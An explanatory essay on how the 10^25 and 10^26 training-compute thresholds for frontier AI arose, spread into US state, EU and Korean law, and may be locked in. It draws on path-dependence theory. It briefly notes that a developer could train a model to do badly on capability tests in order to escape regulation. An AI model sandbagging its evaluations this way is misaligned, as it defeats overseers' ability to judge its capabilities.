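# Path dependence in the early definitions and thresholds used to govern frontier AI

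## What are the thresholds for frontier AI, and what would it mean for them to be locked in?

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write software, answer questions in chemistry or law, and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since 2023, governments and the companies that build these models have tried to oversee them more closely than other software. They usually decide which models count by setting a threshold. Developers have few or no extra duties for models below the threshold, but for models above it they may have to notify a regulator, test for dangerous abilities or guard the model against theft.

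Officials and companies chose most of these thresholds between 2023 and 2025. Later laws and policies copied many of them, while the models changed quickly. This may lead to what social scientists call path dependence, in which early and partly accidental choices shape later ones because each adoption makes it harder to switch. In the extreme case, called lock-in, a choice persists although people know of a better feasible option, because switching would be too expensive or disruptive. Whether the AI thresholds are locked in is an open question, since a threshold can also last because it works.

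### Three kinds of threshold

The simplest kind of threshold is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, a developer feeds the model data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a legal rule applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations, about twice the compute of the largest models at the time. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", its term for the most capable class. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, returned to 10^26.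 Most of its duties apply only if the developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, explains.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. AI companies use these thresholds in their safety policies, usually arranging several into risk tiers, each pairing a level of capability with a set of safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written for Governor Gavin Newsom, gives several examples. In early 2025, Anthropic's third tier applied to a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google's policy had a "critical capability level" for hacking, reached if a model cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten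 or more.

The third kind is a benchmark trigger, a score on a fixed test that suggests a model may be near a capability threshold. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it disclosed that the model had passed an "early warning alert threshold", meaning that a revised version might reach the critical level for cyberattacks within a few months. California lawmakers considered a similar trigger in SB 1047, a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, one draft covered any model that could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

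### How to estimate training compute

For the language models that these laws mostly have in view, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds another 4 operations.

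Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. So C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the European threshold, so the model was presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU rules, but it is well under half of the American threshold, so the model fell outside the US compute test.

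Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed of the computer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26. In practice it would take much longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

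The formula covers pre-training, the main training run. Developers then refine the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. SB 53 counts the compute used for this later work, and a recital of the EU AI Act suggests counting it too. Heim and Koessler argued for leaving it out because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total and developers repeat it so often that regulators would have to keep re-measuring. Two laws with the same 10^26 threshold can therefore cover different models, depending on which training they count.

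### Proxies

Lawmakers are concerned about harms like an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid, and they use compute as a proxy for those risks because it is easy to measure. A minimum driving age works the same way, since an officer at the roadside can check a driver's date of birth but not their maturity.

In AI regulation, compute serves as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that nested proxies are especially likely to stop serving their purpose, partly because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Laws could instead define thresholds directly in terms of capability or risk, but both are much harder to measure. A developer can estimate compute before training a model but generally can't measure the model's capabilities until it has been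 trained.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, so a compute threshold will capture some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They would therefore use it only as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify a regulator and examine their models. Capability tests would then determine which safeguards a model needs. This bears on lock-in because a threshold that measures danger poorly may still be good enough for deciding which models to examine.

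### Path dependence

The best-known example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defines a path-dependent sequence as one in which events far in the past, some of them mostly chance, strongly influence the eventual outcome. In the 1860s, Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a typewriter whose metal typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. He spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters that avoided jamming and had more sensible keyboards, but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

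David bases his explanation on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which people learned on Remington's layout. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers owned, so each choice depended on the other (David calls this technical interrelatedness). The system also became cheaper for each new user as more people used it. Retraining a typist was expensive, while manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

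The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this sort of story in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which considers technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose the first adopter of technology A gets a payoff of 10, and the first adopter of B gets 4. Every ten earlier adopters of A add 1 to its payoff, while every ten earlier adopters of B add 3 to its payoff.

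| Earlier adopters of the same technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and chooses A. The eleventh also chooses A, because it now pays 11 while B, which nobody has tried, still pays 4. After a hundred adoptions, the next person gets 20 from A, but would have gotten 34 from B if everyone before them had chosen it. Each choice was reasonable at the time, but the group ended up with the worse option.

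When adopters have different preferences, chance can determine which technology is locked in. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an earlier version of the model, in which two equally common types of adopter, one preferring A and the other B, arrive in random order. Suppose those who prefer B initially value it at 3 more than A, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the payoff of the technology they chose. Once A leads by more than 30 adopters, even people who prefer B choose A, and A's lead only grows from then on. Likewise, a large enough lead for B makes everyone choose B. Random arrivals will eventually give one technology such a lead, so lock-in is certain, but which technology wins depends on the order in which adopters arrive.

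David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, argued that the reasoning about path dependence in technologies such as typewriters and engines also applies to institutions, because institutions rest on shared expectations and because the codes that people in organisations use to communicate resemble durable equipment. The legal threshold "above 10^26 operations" is arguably such a code, since it lets an engineer, a company lawyer and a regulator identify the same models without a long discussion.

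In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) argues that politics is especially prone to path dependence. He uses the term narrowly, to mean that each step along a path makes it harder to leave, rather than loosely, to mean that history matters. Following Arthur, he gives four reasons why this happens: high set-up costs encourage people to stick with one option, they get better at using it with practice, it becomes more useful as others adopt it, and people tend to back whichever option they expect to win.

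On Pierson's account, politics has all of these, along with some features that make matters worse. Results depend on many people acting together. Binding rules are everywhere, and those who hold authority can use it to entrench their advantage. Causes and effects are hard to identify, so a poor arrangement may go unnoticed for years. The usual correctives are also weak. Political institutions face little competition, politicians focus on the short term, and the designers of constitutions and legislatures often deliberately make them hard to change.

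### When is persistence a failure?

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, argues that talk of lock-in proves much less than it seems to, because it can mean any of three things. First-degree path dependence, the weakest claim, means only that an early choice had lasting effects, which may do no harm. Someone who first parted their hair on the left on a whim may do so for life and lose nothing by it. Second-degree path dependence means that the choice turned out badly but nobody could have known at the time, which the paper counts as regrettable but not inefficient. Only third-degree path dependence is a real failure, because people passed up a feasible option that they knew, or could have known, was better.

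They add that this last kind should be rare in markets, because anyone who spots the better option can profit by promoting it. Their test case is the competition between the Betamax and VHS videotape formats in the 1970s. Betamax came first, but VHS won because its bigger cassette held more tape and buyers wanted longer recordings. This contradicts the popular story that VHS was the inferior format and won through an accident of early adoption.

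The keyboard story has not held up well either. Liebowitz and Margolis regard the evidence for a superior rival layout as highly problematic. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) finds that QWERTY was about as close to optimal as its designers' resources allowed in 1873, given the temporary problem they faced. This weakens the idea that the layout was an accident.

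Pierson accepts remediability as the right standard for policy advice, but replies that historians explaining why a society went one way still need to know about unavoidable mistakes. He adds that the market's remedies barely exist in politics. Unlike the inventor of a better recorder, someone who writes a better legal definition cannot patent it and profit when a parliament adopts it.

Pierson seems right on the second point, so there is less reason to assume that bad thresholds will correct themselves. But the question about AI thresholds is partly one of policy, and there the stricter standard should apply. If officials chose a number in good faith in 2023 and it looked poor once later models appeared, that is second-degree path dependence. To show lock-in, a critic has to name a replacement that legislators could adopt and that would be worth the trouble of switching. If the total burden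 of changing a definition outweighs the benefit, keeping it is sensible. The worrying case is one in which everyone would benefit from changing together, but the burden on whoever goes first is too great.

### Drift

A rule can also go wrong without being changed. The political scientist Jacob Hacker, writing about American social policy, used the term "drift" for cases where a programme's text stays the same while the risks people face change, so the programme protects them less. Drift doesn't require a self-reinforcing process.

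A fixed compute threshold can cover more models over time, but it can also start to miss powerful ones. When the White House chose 10^26 operations in 2023, no known model had reached it. By October 2025, outside analysts estimated that a few models had exceeded the same figure in SB 53, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that as developers learn to get more out of each operation, a static threshold "can drift away from the capability it was meant to capture" and miss powerful models that took less compute to train. Both can happen at once, so an unchanged figure is little evidence that the policy has stayed the same.

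### Warnings about early choices

Bommasani and colleagues, who were close to the drafting of these rules, told California that early design choices "can create enduring path dependencies", citing the internet as evidence. The internet's first engineers wrote protocols for a small, trusting community and treated security as secondary. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10% of them. The weaknesses persisted after the scandal and were still present when the internet came into commercial use.

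This is a fair example of lock-in, but a loose fit for legal thresholds. Replacing a protocol means changing software on a vast number of machines that must keep communicating with each other, whereas changing the 10^25 figure means amending a text, which may be politically hard but breaks no equipment. The same paper evidently treats revision as possible, since it urges policymakers to provide ways to update threshold values and to replace the metric itself.

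In November 2026, after SB 53 had been law for a year, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, repeated the warning. It describes a dilemma in which acting too soon "risks entrenching ineffective policies" but waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect California's first decisions, including which companies the rules should cover, to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The report is not independent confirmation of the earlier one, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both and several other contributors overlap. Both reports are also forecasts, so they give a reason to look for lock-in, but whether it has happened must be checked case by case.

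### Four tests

Four questions make the search concrete.

1. Was the first choice contingent? Suppose officials with the same information could easily have picked another number or another measure. Then accident played a part. If nearly anyone in their position would have chosen the same thing, the later copies may just reflect a good reason that still holds.

2. What reproduces it? Path dependence needs a mechanism, such as lawmakers who copy a neighbour's text to spare companies a second set of rules, or firms that have built their compliance work around one definition. Mere inattention points to drift instead.

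3. What would leaving it cost, and who would pay? The bill might include a new vote in a legislature, fresh legal uncertainty, or the loss of a common standard across borders. A threshold that an agency can change by notice is in a very different position from one that needs a new statute.

4. Is a better option available? It has to be feasible as well as more accurate. For a first filter, that means regulators can check it early and cheaply. For a rule about safeguards, a slower and more exact test may be acceptable.

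A threshold is locked in, in the sense that matters for policy, when something actively reproduces it, it is hard to abandon, and a better option is known. Its history helps explain how it was adopted but isn't part of this test. If no better option is known, even a crude, old threshold may be the right one to keep.

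## Where did the figures 10^25 and 10^26 come from?

The two figures entered policy within six weeks of each other. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, with its threshold of 10^26 operations, on 30 October 2023. On 8 December, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed on an AI Act with a threshold of 10^25. The origin of the American figure is better documented.

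### Early proposals

One of the first publicly suggested figures came from Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), his April testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he proposed making companies report large training runs under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over private industry. His example of a large run was one using more than 10^27 "bit operations", a smaller unit than the FLOP. If each calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, 10^27 bit operations is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but Matheny gave neither a conversion nor a reason for the figure.

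In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) brought 10^26 into the discussion in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper had 24 authors, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted rules for general-purpose models that might have dangerous capabilities, but admitted that nobody could reliably tell in advance which models those would be. In an appendix on legal definitions, they wrote that they had no definite recommendation, then used 10^26 to illustrate two options. Regulators could treat any general-purpose model trained with more than "for example" 10^26 operations as potentially dangerous, or they could exempt every model below "(say)" 10^26, so that small companies and university labs would know the rules did not apply to them. In a footnote, they estimated that the compute for a training run of that size would cost around $100 million or more.

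The appendix doesn't derive the 10^26 figure, but Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no broadly capable model so far seemed to have the dangerous capabilities they had in mind. Exempting models below 10^26 would have exempted every model then known. Some of them would have preferred to regulate any model that went beyond existing ones, for instance by using more training compute than any model already in use.

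The closest thing to a published reason for 10^26 came on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the executive order. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had earlier worked on technology policy at the White House, told another Senate subcommittee that security rules could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before" (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). On this reasoning, the threshold was deliberately set above existing models so that the rules would apply only to models of an untried size.

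### Why compute won

In the summer of 2023, two Washington research groups, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security, held workshops on how to define frontier AI. Besides compute, participants discussed benchmark scores, the money or energy spent on development, and how deeply a model was integrated into society, according to Toner and Fist's *Regulating the AI Frontier*. The EU already used a similar measure, the number of users, to decide which online platforms face its strictest rules.

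Capability tests can't be run until the model is finished, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes further difficulties. Evaluators had no standard tests, so two competent teams could reach different answers about the same model. Test questions sometimes leak into the training data and inflate the score. A developer that wanted to stay outside the rules could train a model to do badly on the relevant test. It is also far harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one.

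The number of users is unknown until after release, which is too late for a rule about how to guard a model during training. Spending can be known in advance and tracks compute closely. But chip prices fall and companies get different discounts, so the same training run would be above a dollar threshold for one developer and below it for another.

Compute avoids most of these problems. Developers plan how much they will use before training starts, because chips are expensive and a big run occupies thousands of them for months. Outsiders can check the amount too, since cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour and can confirm a total without seeing how the model works. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it will generally end up with a weaker model. A high threshold also leaves out small companies and academics, who can't afford runs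 that large.

The evidence linking compute to ability comes from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as developers increase compute, data and parameters together. Practical skills improve less regularly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but performance rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that such scoring is often appropriate, since the answer to a sum is either right or wrong.

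If skills can appear without warning as models grow, it makes sense to closely examine any model much bigger than its predecessors. This supports using compute as a filter but not any particular threshold, because the smooth curves have no break at 10^25 or 10^26, and different skills jumped at different model sizes.

The compute thresholds drew criticism at the time and afterwards. Toner and Fist doubted that compute alone would work for long, partly because companies would find creative ways of counting it. They compared it with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led people to split large payments into smaller ones. Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute thresholds as a proxy for risk, according to *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an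 Associated Press story published by KSL. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, told the same reporter that the measure was "sort of the best thing we have". These claims are compatible, since a weak guide to risk can still be the best first filter available.

### What the executive order required

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. A company had to report its training plans, who held the model's parameters, and how it protected both from theft. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behavior. Until official guidance on red-teaming existed, those results had to include any tests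 the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

Commerce was to define which models counted and to update the definition regularly. Until it did, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. A separate duty covered data-center clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so the two figures are consistent, though there is no statement in the order that one was derived from the other.

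The order used 10^26 a second time when it told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The figure was again a proxy for capability, this time combined with the size of the cluster. *Cloud Wars* (Blue and Shankar, 2024) calls this an arbitrary indicator of malicious activity. The criticism has merit, since a hostile user could do plenty of harm with a much smaller model.

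Section 4.2 gives no reason for any of these numbers. The biological figure is a thousand times lower than the general one, probably because specialised scientific models need far less compute than chatbots. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took a tiny fraction of the compute of a leading language model. MegaSyn, a small drug-discovery tool, produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours when researchers set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Neither example explains the choice of 10^23 in particular. The lower threshold also required someone to decide how much of a mixed dataset must be biological before the data count as "primarily" biological, a problem the general threshold avoids.

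Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes both figures as interim, and the order's text supports this. Commerce proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

### Who chose 10^26?

The resemblance between Alstott's testimony and the order has drawn attention, some of it hostile. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to RAND demanding that it explain its role in drafting the order. The letter cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked on section 4 in particular. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

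Cruz's letter is partisan, and its claim that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations is exaggerated. Alstott wanted frontier developers to maintain proper security and undergo independent assessment, and thought the government could hold back models that failed. Section 4.2 required companies only to report on their own security and their own tests. Still, the order uses the same figure as Alstott, his testimony came shortly before it, and RAND evidently helped with the drafting. It is reasonable to infer that 10^26 reached the order through this small circle of researchers and former officials. RAND's involvement doesn't show who put the number in, or whether anyone in the White House argued for another.

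### How Europe arrived at 10^25

The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 placed duties on all developers of foundation models, with no compute threshold. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Under the compromise reached in December, all developers of general-purpose models got fairly light duties, mostly about documentation and copyright, and a smaller group got heavier ones. The negotiators used compute to define the smaller group.

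The negotiators of the EU AI Act met behind closed doors, and the Act itself does not explain why they chose a threshold of 10^25. Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes before the articles, calls training compute one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities and says that the threshold should change with the technology. This gives an official reason for using training compute, but not for setting the threshold at 10^25. A question-and-answer page that the European Commission issued after the deal comes closer to explaining the number, noting that it covered the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Covering those models may well have been the negotiators' aim, but the page is weak evidence of how they chose the number.

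In the final text of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, compute is only one part of the test for systemic risk. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51(1), a model poses systemic risk if it has such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. This threshold stays fixed unless the Commission amends it, even though the definition of high-impact capabilities shifts as the most advanced models improve.

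When the Commission designates a model itself, it considers the criteria in Annex XIII: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, training compute, the model's types of input and output, its benchmark results, its reach among businesses (presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU) and its number of registered end users. The criteria passed over in favour of compute as a first filter were therefore kept as a second route into the same category.

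A developer whose model crosses 10^25, or who learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under Article 52, the developer can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing, with its notification, that the model exceptionally does not pose such risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the systemic-risk category, and the developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The burden of proof lies with the developer, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected few to succeed.

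### The thresholds beside GPT-4, and in dollars

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the obvious point of comparison for both governments. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, but outside estimates cluster around 2 × 10^25 operations. On those estimates, the European threshold of 10^25 is about half of GPT-4's training compute, and the American threshold of 10^26 is about five times it. Gemini Ultra, which Google announced two days before the EU deal, probably used about 5 × 10^25 operations.

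Estimates of GPT-4's training compute differed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *White House Policy on AI* put 10^26 at roughly two orders of magnitude above GPT-4, which implies that GPT-4 took about 10^24. If so, GPT-4 would have fallen well below the European threshold. The usual estimate, about twenty times higher, is much better supported, but the gap suggests how little outsiders could be sure of when these numbers went into law.

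Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the dollar cost of reaching the thresholds in early 2024. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* assumes Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at low precision, running at 40% of full speed and rented at $2 an hour. Each chip then does 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 34.7 million chip-hours, or $69.4 million. Clark multiplies this cost by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed hardware. The table gives his results for 10^25 and 10^26 and extends the same method to the other two figures.

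| Training compute | Compared with GPT-4 | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (US, biological models) | 1/200 | about $100,000 |
| 10^25 (EU) | 1/2 | $10.4 million |
| 10^26 (US) | 5 times | $104 million |
| 10^27 (the highest early proposal) | 50 times | about $1 billion |

These costs cover only renting chips for one training run and exclude the rest of a model's development. By Clark's method, a run the size of GPT-4's would cost about $21 million, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million. His figure presumably included staff, experiments and older, slower chips.

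Clark predicted from this comparison that the EU would end up regulating far more companies and systems than it had expected when it drafted the law. Very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million, and Clark guessed that these included Mistral, a French start-up. The argument depends only on the price of chips, which anyone could have looked up in December 2023.

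### How contingent were the figures?

The choice of compute owed little to chance. Other people with the same information would probably also have chosen it, at least as a first filter.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* records proposals at 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27. Much of the difference between the American threshold of 10^26 and the European one of 10^25 reflects their different purposes. A regulator who wanted a round power of ten above every existing model would have picked 10^26, since 10^25 would have caught GPT-4 and 10^27 would not have applied until training runs cost about a billion dollars. The lower figure would have suited a regulator who wanted to include GPT-4 but not much smaller models. This explanation is a reconstruction, though it fits Alstott's testimony and the Commission's remark. There is little evidence that the White House chose 10^26 because it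 meant about $100 million. The order doesn't mention the cost, and Anderljung and colleagues mention it only in a footnote.

Given those purposes, the figures were accidental mostly in being powers of ten. A threshold of 6 × 10^25 would also have been above every model known in October 2023, and a European threshold of 2 × 10^25 might have exempted some of the smaller developers Clark had in mind. These differences mattered less than they seem to, because training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the two thresholds was only about 20 months of growth, and a threshold three times too high or too low would have been off by nine or ten months.

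## Why were the figures copied into later laws, and who can change them?

The figure of 10^26 was meant as a stopgap, but it outlasted the executive order that introduced it. By the end of 2026, nearly two years after President Trump revoked the order, the figure was in the laws of California, New York, Illinois and South Korea, and in a draft federal bill. The European figure of 10^25 was also unchanged, although the European Commission can change it without a new law.

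### How 10^26 spread

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier models, copies the executive order's phrase "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" word for word. Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers and play little part in training most large models, so someone drafting the phrase from scratch might not have thought to mention them.

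California first borrowed the figure for SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. It also covered versions of those models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

The cost condition would, in effect, have raised the compute threshold automatically as chips became cheaper. Clark estimated that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $104 million in early 2024, so the two conditions started out nearly equal. Over time, $100 million would have bought more and more compute, and the dollar condition would have decided which models were covered.

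Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting, among other things, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and which has the same compute threshold. SB 53 requires much less of companies, mainly publication and reporting. That probably explains why Newsom signed it better than any change of mind about compute does.

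The Commerce Department used the figure again in January 2025, in its AI diffusion rule. Companies would have needed a licence to export the parameters of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the parameters were already public. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best public ones, so it would have covered fewer models as the public ones improved. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The two main federal texts that relied on 10^26 were therefore gone when California enacted SB 53 four months later.

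New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, describes how the Act's definition changed. It began with a compute threshold similar to SB 53's and, like SB 1047, a $100 million floor on the cost of compute. It also covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model. In March 2026, legislators removed the cost floor and the distillation provision and adopted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, match that language.

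South Korea also uses 10^26, but set the figure by presidential decree. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies safety duties to systems above a training compute threshold and lets the government set that threshold by decree. The government can therefore change it without a vote in the National Assembly.

Regulators could choose a figure other than 10^26 when they had a clearly different purpose, as the US Treasury did when it restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. Its rule, which took effect in January 2025, banned investment connected with models above 10^25 operations and required notice for some above 10^23. The Treasury needed lower figures because it wanted to cover Chinese models that were behind the American frontier.

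The states also copied selectively. SB 53 has no counterpart to the order's lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, though it names biological weapons among the risks it covers. California also did not keep the requirement that the Commerce Department regularly revise the definition, so the placeholder definition spread without the process that was supposed to replace it.

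### What SB 53 does with the figure

SB 53 classifies developers first by training compute and then by revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any business, so a supermarket chain with enough revenue would qualify if it trained a model above the compute threshold.

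All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new frontier model when they release it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

Large frontier developers have heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, release summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The framework must describe the capability thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Compute therefore determines who must have a framework, while companies judge whether their models' abilities are dangerous, which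 is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended.

The civil penalties for breaking these reporting and framework rules, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A small company that crosses the 10^26 threshold has some paperwork to do but faces little risk of a fine. Covering such a company by mistake would do it little harm, so legislators had less reason to worry about the exact number.

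Legislators also knew that the law would not cover every risk. They acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may be needed then.

By 2025 the figure also had a different effect. The White House had in effect asked for advance notice of models that did not exist yet, but by the time Newsom signed SB 53, a few of the leading models had passed 10^26. The tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds equaled about 20 months of growth, and August 2025 was 20 months after the EU deal of December 2023. California's 10^26 was therefore about as high, relative to the models of its day, as Europe's 10^25 had been when negotiators agreed on it.

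This was convenient for California, which wanted to cover only the leading developers. If legislators had followed Alstott's reasoning and chosen a number several times larger than any existing model, they would have needed a higher one. They kept the old figure even though the original reason for it no longer applied, and models had grown enough that it happened to suit California's purpose.

### California's weaker power to update

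Each version of the California legislation gave officials less power over the definition. Under SB 1047, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation from January 2027, while the $100 million floor stayed in the statute. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General update definitions by regulation. The enacted law gives nobody that power, but requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and go to the legislature, which does not have to act on them.

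Legislators may reasonably want to keep control of the definition, since it determines which companies the law regulates. But this arrangement is slow. If the department recommended a new figure on the last permitted day and legislators passed it in 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, because most California statutes start on the first of January after they pass. At fourfold growth a year, the compute of leading models would by then have risen more than twentyfold since Newsom signed the law.

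The criteria that SB 53 requires the department to consider also favour the kind of definition the law already has. The department must look at whether developers can know before training or deployment that they will be covered. It must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on all of these criteria, and tests of dangerous abilities mostly do badly. The criteria are sensible for a first filter, but any replacement would have to outperform compute on them.

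The department must also take account of similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and must align with any federal definition as far as that fits the law's purposes. This gives California a reason to keep 10^26 while other governments use it, but would push the state to follow Congress if Congress chose a different figure.

### Europe's unused power

The EU AI Act gives the Commission much more authority. Under Article 51(3), the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a measure it writes itself under powers granted by an existing law. It can also add benchmarks and indicators to the test. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might warrant a change. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the article as a duty to update the thresholds when necessary, though "when necessary" leaves the Commission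 considerable discretion.

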